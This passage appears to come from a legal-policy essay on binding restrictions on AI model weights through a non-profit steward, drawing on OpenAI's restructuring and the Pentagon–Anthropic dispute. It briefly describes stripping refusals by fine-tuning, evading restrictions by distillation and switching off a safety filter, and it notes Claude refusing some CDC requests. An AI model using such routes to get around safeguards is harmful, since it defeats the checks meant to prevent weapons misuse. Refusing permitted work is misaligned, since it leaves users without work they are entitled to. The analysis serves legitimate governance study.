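Musk promised to appeal, but a party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over, and xAI's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that, as of 10 August, she had not ruled on the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. She had appointed a mediator in July to try to settle the whole dispute. An xAI appeal that made news that summer belongs to a separate trade-secrets suit, according to International Business Times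 Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

The ruling on standing could help other donors in California, though it is one federal trial judge's reading of state law and does not bind other courts. The verdict shows how easily a donor can lose the right to sue by waiting. A land trust visits the farm every year, but Musk had no right to inspect OpenAI. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of "substantially all" the charity's assets. Musk was also a competitor by the time he sued, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. A steward with a duty to monitor the developer and no competing business would avoid both problems.

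### Whether the purpose survived

Supporters of the deal can point out that the charity would have lost control of the business under OpenAI's first proposal, but under the final plan it appoints the board and can stop a model release. Delaware Senator Chris Coons praised the agreement for keeping a non-profit in control while leaving the company free to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The attorneys general also got their terms before the transaction closed, whereas at Meadowood it took more than seven years to undo the release of an easement.

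The critics' best evidence is a change in the directors' duties. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, warned before the terms were final that directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission above everything else unless the charter said so. The old subsidiary's operating agreement imposed that duty. The new charter makes the mission the only consideration in safety and security decisions. In other decisions, such as what to charge or which customers get a new model first, the directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns.

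Other critics doubt that the foundation will use the powers it has. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the boards supports his view, since only two of the foundation's directors have to stay off the company's board. The others may have to enforce conditions against a company they also direct. Bonta's agreement requires annual training for these directors on their duties to each board, but a land trust would probably not consider training enough if most of its directors also ran the development company that owned the farm.

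The foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, and with them the first two conditions in the table. As at Myrtle Grove, the holder could agree to loosen the terms, and the owner would have no reason to object. Bonta would probably get notice, because giving up the shares would normally mean a change of control.

The attorneys general preserved the charity's control but accepted a weaker version of its purpose. The charity stopped owning OpenAI's technology directly in 2019, and in 2025 the mission stopped taking priority in ordinary business decisions. The charity's own board approved both changes. Still, the attorneys general would have risked a lot by going to court instead, because the only judge to consider whether Musk's gifts had created a trust thought the question could go either way.

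### Duties without an interest in the weights

These conditions bind the foundation, the company or their directors, but none creates an interest in a particular set of weights that would bind whoever acquired it. The closest equivalent is a services contract that requires the company to give the foundation reasonable access to its models and research without charge. If the two disagree about how much the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. The foundation can enforce that contract against the company, but not against someone who buys the weights.

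Microsoft's rights are also contractual. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that artificial general intelligence exists, whichever comes first.

The charity kept control after the 2019 transfer because the new owner of the technology was its own subsidiary. If the foundation approved the sale of one model's weights to an outside developer, it could insist on conditions in the contract, but the buyer would have no other duty to OpenAI's mission. A later buyer might not be bound even by those conditions.

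## A steward's restriction on weights and compute, tested event by event

OpenAI's reorganisation left nobody outside the company with a right over its model weights that would bind a buyer. The example below supposes that a developer grants such a right to a steward. The developer, the steward and the dollar figures are invented.

The developer has trained a language model that can supply a great deal of information about biology, some of it useful for making a weapon. The developer gives a non-profit steward the right to forbid anyone to run the model unless two safeguards are working: a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and a log of blocked requests that the steward may inspect. The developer still owns the model and may sell access to it or the weights outright. A buyer would pay $500 million for the weights without the restriction and $400 million with it.

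The steward may not run the model itself. According to Van Houweling, William Whyte described an easement as buying from the owner "his right to louse [the property] up", and the steward acquires much the same right from the developer. CAITE, the 2023 proposal for trusted enforcement, is similar, but its host would enforce ethical licence terms for many owners at once. This steward looks after one model and needs a right that lasts after the developer sells the model.

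### Five forms of the same restriction

In the simplest form, the developer promises by contract to keep the safeguards on. The steward can sue the developer for breaking that promise, but cannot sue a stranger who never made it.

The developer could instead transfer its copyright and trade-secret rights in the weights to the steward, which would license the model back on condition that the safeguards run. This would give the steward a claim against third parties, but only to the extent that copyright or trade-secret law protects the weights. It would also make the steward the owner of an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which few developers or their lenders would accept.

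A third possibility is a security interest. The developer agrees to pay the steward $100 million, an amount equal to the drop in the sale price, if anyone runs the model without the safeguards, and offers the weights as collateral. As with the chip, a court might still refuse to enforce the payment because it is a penalty. And if running the model without safeguards later became worth $300 million, the owner could pay the $100 million and do so.

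A new statute could make the steward's right an interest in the weights that binds whoever holds them, as the easement acts did for land.

In the hardware version, a cloud company rents the developer 10,000 chips under a lease that requires the safeguards, and promises the steward that it will cut off the chips if the steward reports a breach. The cloud company can do this in minutes, without waiting for a judge. Losing 10,000 chips would cripple a service with millions of users, but it would not stop someone from running a single unfiltered copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, barely enough to hold it.

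### Seven events

The table gives the likely results under American law, assuming the steward has signed and filed everything correctly. The statute column assumes a well-drafted federal law.

| Event | Contract | Licence from the steward | Security interest | Statute | Leased compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Still binds the developer | Continues | Continues | Continues | Lease continues |
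| Reverse triangular merger | Still binds the developer | Probably continues | Continues | Continues | Lease continues |
| Asset sale | Buyer is free unless it signs | Buyer needs the steward's permission, if the law protects the weights | Follows the weights | Binds the buyer | Weights can move to other chips |
| Bankruptcy | Becomes a claim for damages | Sale probably needs the steward's consent | Court can pay the steward off | Continues | Trustee keeps to the lease or returns the chips |
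| Lender foreclosure | Buyer is free | Lender gets the licence at most | Continues only if it ranks first | Continues if registered first or the lender agreed | Lender cannot take the chips |
| Paid release | Two signatures end it | Steward can waive the condition | Steward can cancel it | Needs a court | Steward can waive its rights |
| State compulsion | Order may excuse the breach | Weak protection | Order may excuse the payment | Depends on the order and the statute | State can order the cloud company to keep the chips running |

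### Mergers and the ban on assignment

A share sale changes who owns the developer but does not move the weights. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. New investors could then own part of the company, but the company remained the party to its contracts.

A reverse triangular merger has much the same effect. The buyer sets up a new subsidiary and merges it into the target company, which survives under the buyer's full ownership. Roche Diagnostics bought BioVeris this way in 2007, as Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds Reverse Triangular Mergers Do Not Trigger ‘Assignment’* explains. The licensing agreements for BioVeris's patents prohibited assignment by operation of law without consent, and Meso Scale Diagnostics claimed the merger was such an assignment.

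The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Roche in February 2013 (Gallardo, 2013, *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions*). The law firm BakerHostetler quotes the court's reasoning that a merger does not generally assign assets that the surviving company owned before it and still owns afterwards. The question was new in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. A federal court in California had reached the opposite result over a software licence in SQL Solutions v. Oracle (1991). A steward that licenses weights to a Californian developer should therefore say in the licence what happens in a merger.

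The Delaware ruling does little to weaken a promise about use, because a developer that has promised to keep the filter on is still bound after the merger. The ruling matters if the steward was relying on a right to veto any transfer of the weights, because a buyer can take over the whole company without triggering that right, as TTAM did with the 23andMe subsidiary. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, concludes that non-assignment clauses have limits. The steward needs a clause that expressly covers mergers and changes of control. The clause should also treat a copy sent to a parent company as a transfer, or the new owner could have the weights copied to its own servers the day after the deal.

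### Insolvency and a tempting offer

In an ordinary asset sale, the developer could collect $500 million from a buyer who never signed the contract. The steward would then have the same weak claims as the steward of the resold chip.

In a bankruptcy, a contractual promise becomes an unsecured claim. A steward that owned the rights and licensed them out would be better protected, because a trustee normally can't transfer a copyright or patent licence to a buyer without the licensor's consent. It is less certain that the same rule applies to a licence of secret weights.

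Whether the restriction survives foreclosure depends mainly on whether the steward's right or the lender's came first. Suppose a lender is owed $350 million and holds the weights as collateral. A sale at the restricted price of $400 million would still repay the loan in full, so the lender could agree to let the steward's right rank ahead of its own. But a model loses value quickly once rivals overtake it, so a cautious lender might want part of the loan repaid before agreeing.

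The steward may be the weak point, because under every form except the statute it can give up its right by agreement. If a buyer offered it $20 million for a release worth $100 million to the buyer, the steward could pay for several years of work on other models. The National Trust nearly accepted a worse bargain at Myrtle Grove. A state attorney general who learned of such a deal might object that a charity was abandoning its purpose.

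### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two restrictions

A government can also press a developer to drop a restriction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such pressure on Anthropic in 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024 under a special usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

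In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the government now also calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

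Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March, and the courts disagreed about them.

Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that the statute covered only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation,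 whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

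### What a steward could have done

The usage policy was purely contractual. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means, and could not change or shut down a model after delivery. A steward could not have seen how the department used Claude either, since a classified network would be very unlikely to admit an outside inspector.

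Restrictions trained into the weights work without an inspector, and they worried the appeals court. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The two courts' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was describing models already delivered, and Anthropic could still train the next version differently.

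There was little evidence of actual trouble. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but in Lin's account the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether the policy covered an overseas operation. Lin found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. But the appeals court asked only whether the government's determination was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

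The department had a real concern, though. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. The concern applies at least as strongly to a steward. An under secretary complained that the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions, and if a steward had held the restriction, the department would have had to call a charity instead.

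If Anthropic had handed the two restrictions to a steward in advance, threatening it would have been pointless, because it could no longer have agreed to drop them. But the department could still have excluded Claude, since the supplier's reasons don't matter under the D.C. Circuit's test. The department also had other suppliers. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a developer that had given up the power to compromise could not limit such a loss.

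Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model without its safeguards. The Act protects a company from damages or penalties for complying with an order, so a steward with only a contract or a secured payment might get nothing. If a statute had made the steward's right a form of property, the steward could at least claim compensation, as the holder of a condemned easement can.

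Governments can also add restrictions. Harris and Cho describe export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed on two Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted on 30 June.

### Copies, student models and successors

A court could order Beverly Platner to restore the meadow in Lyme because there was only one meadow and it was still there. A judge can order a developer to delete its copy of a model, but the order does not remove a copy on a drive in another country, where the courts need not recognise the steward's right.

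People can also change the weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Henderson and Lemley found no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of openly released weights, though some researchers are trying to make it more expensive. In the example, the main safeguard is a separate filter, so someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without it.

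Distillation does not require copying the weights. A developer asks one model, the teacher, many questions and trains another, the student, on the answers. Henderson and Lemley write that anyone with access to a model can do this fairly easily. Variant, an investment firm, argues in *License to Distill* that the teacher's owner has a weaker legal claim if the other developer had authorised access than if it used fake accounts. The student might acquire much of the teacher's knowledge of biology without being bound by the steward's restriction.

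Developers would most often escape the restriction by building a better model, which they regularly do anyway. The restriction would still be worth enforcing, because the old model could help someone make a weapon just as much as before. But most customers would have moved to a model the restriction didn't cover.

The restriction therefore needs a clause on successors. One version would cover any model that starts from the restricted weights, or that takes more than a stated share of its training data from the restricted model's answers. It would miss a new model trained from scratch. Another version would cover any model that does at least as well as the original on a named test of dangerous biology. That would include models trained from scratch, unless the developer trained them to do badly on the test. A limit based on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but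 better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power.

It seems fairest to apply the capability test only to the original developer and its affiliates, and the origin test to everyone. Someone who buys the farm in the earlier examples does not have to restrict the other farms they own, and a company that buys the weights should likewise be free to train an unrelated model. Binding the developer's future models has a parallel in lending, where a security interest can cover property the borrower has yet to acquire. If a team of engineers left and built a similar model at a new company, neither test would apply to it, and only a general law could restrict it.

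### How a steward would catch a breach

For a model that customers reach over the internet, the steward can open ordinary accounts and send test requests that the filter should block. If the operator has switched off the filter for a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

If the filter is off for 1% of requests, a steward who sends about 300 test requests has a 95% chance of hitting at least one unfiltered request. The tests cost little to run, but they only work if the operator can't recognise the steward's accounts. They would also miss an operator who switched off the filter for one favoured customer. To detect that, the steward would have to compare the log with billing records, inspect the servers, or hear from an employee.

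Leaked copies are harder to trace. The steward can keep a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file. An exact copy has the same fingerprint, but changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different one. To identify an altered copy, the steward could ask the suspect model hundreds of odd questions and check whether it makes the same rare mistakes as the original. Matching mistakes would be evidence of a common origin, though a model trained on the original's outputs might make some of them too. The steward would probably never notice a copy run on a private server with no outside users.

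### A draft statute

A statute along the lines of the easement acts might contain these provisions.

1. A developer may give a qualified steward the right to forbid anyone to run a model without listed safeguards. The right binds every later holder of the weights and of the successors that the grant describes.
2. The right takes effect when both parties enter it in a public registry. The entry names the developer, the steward and the safeguards and includes the fingerprint of the weights, which stay secret. Registration counts as notice to everyone.
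3. A steward must be a public body or a charity whose purposes include AI safety. It must have technical staff and enough money for the work, and nobody may sit on both its board and a developer's.
4. The steward reports to the attorney general every year. If it fails to act within 60 days of learning of a breach, the attorney general may sue, and so may any other charity that the grant names.
5. The steward and the owner may replace one safeguard with another that an independent tester finds at least as effective. Any other release needs a public notice and a court's finding that the restriction no longer reduces the risk. Any payment for a release goes to similar work.
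6. The right lasts ten years. A court may renew it if the model could still cause the harm.
7. The right survives sales, mergers, bankruptcy and foreclosure, and nobody may force the steward to accept money instead. A loan secured on the weights before registration ranks ahead unless the lender agrees otherwise.
8. A lawful government order suspends the right only for the use and period that the order covers. The agency must tell the attorney general, in confidence if necessary.

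The seventh provision borrows from the environmental covenant act, and its part about money would help the steward make the argument that succeeded for the neighbours in Gouveia. The fourth and fifth respond to the failure at Meadowood, where nobody with the right to sue acted for years. Registration would still do little against a thief, or someone who downloaded an altered copy and had no reason to check a registry.

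A federal statute would be a better basis for the restriction than a state one, because a state could not limit what federal agencies do, and federal copyright law might override a state right to control copies of weights. Copyright law is less likely to override a state right to forbid running a model, since it doesn't cover running software.

Henderson and Lemley note that the California AI Transparency Act already requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. They also quote a 2024 federal report that raised the possibility of an agency approving model licences before developers release weights. They prefer legislation to private terms, and the draft only partly meets that preference. The legislature would decide who may hold a restriction and how it ends, but each developer would still choose what to restrict.

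### The cost of testing

Suppose the steward tests four covered models or major updates a year at $750,000 each, for a total of $3 million. Under the endowment formula for land trusts, a 4% payout requires a fund of $3 million / 0.04 = $75 million, or 2,500 times the fund for the 200-acre farm. If the cost of testing rises two percentage points a year faster than inflation, the payout must fall to 2% and the fund must double to $150 million.

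A fund for only ten years can be much smaller, because the steward can spend the capital as well as the income. At the same 4% return after inflation, it needs

$3 million × (1 − 1.04^−10) / 0.04 ≈ $24 million.

But the money runs out just as the restriction comes up for renewal, when a steward might be tempted to let it lapse. The statute could make the current owner pay for each renewal.

Suing a developer with far more money would add to a steward's costs, and a handful of stewards would be too few to insure one another as land trusts do through Terrafirma.

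The developer would also have to want the arrangement. It would give up $100 million in resale value and pay another $24 million to $75 million for the fund. It could not deduct the $100 million, because the deduction for conservation easements covers only land. Some developers might think the credibility was worth the price, particularly if customers or insurers asked for it. Without such pressure, or a tax incentive like the one that built up the land trusts, developers would probably grant very few of these restrictions.

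### Rigidity, unsafe lock-in and capture

A permanent rule about a fast-changing technology may soon prevent good uses. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control are a mild example. A public-health agency may need the biological information that a filter blocks, and in an outbreak it can't wait for a hearing. The grant can exempt named kinds of users from the start and let the steward approve others within a day. No one can foresee every good use when writing the grant, which is a reason for a ten-year term.

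A listed safeguard may also become unsafe. If researchers found a way around the filter, a badly written grant might force every operator to keep using it because the registry listed it. The drafter can avoid this by specifying a result, such as the share of test requests that the filter must block. The Lyme declaration took this approach when it prohibited the destruction of vegetation without listing the means. But any fixed test becomes less useful once developers know what is in it. The steward would have to keep writing new tests, and an owner could fairly complain that the terms of the restriction were changing.

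Steward capture is the hardest of these problems to solve. A developer that paid the steward every year could threaten to stop, so the money should come at the outset. The bar on shared directors would prevent an overlap like the one between OpenAI's two boards. The steward would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer or hope to. A rival could try to use the steward to delay a competitor, or a government could pressure it as the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. The attorney general and the second charity give some protection against a steward that does too little. If the steward demands too much, the owner could ask a court to decide whether the safeguards meet the registered standard, but the ruling might come too late for a product launch.
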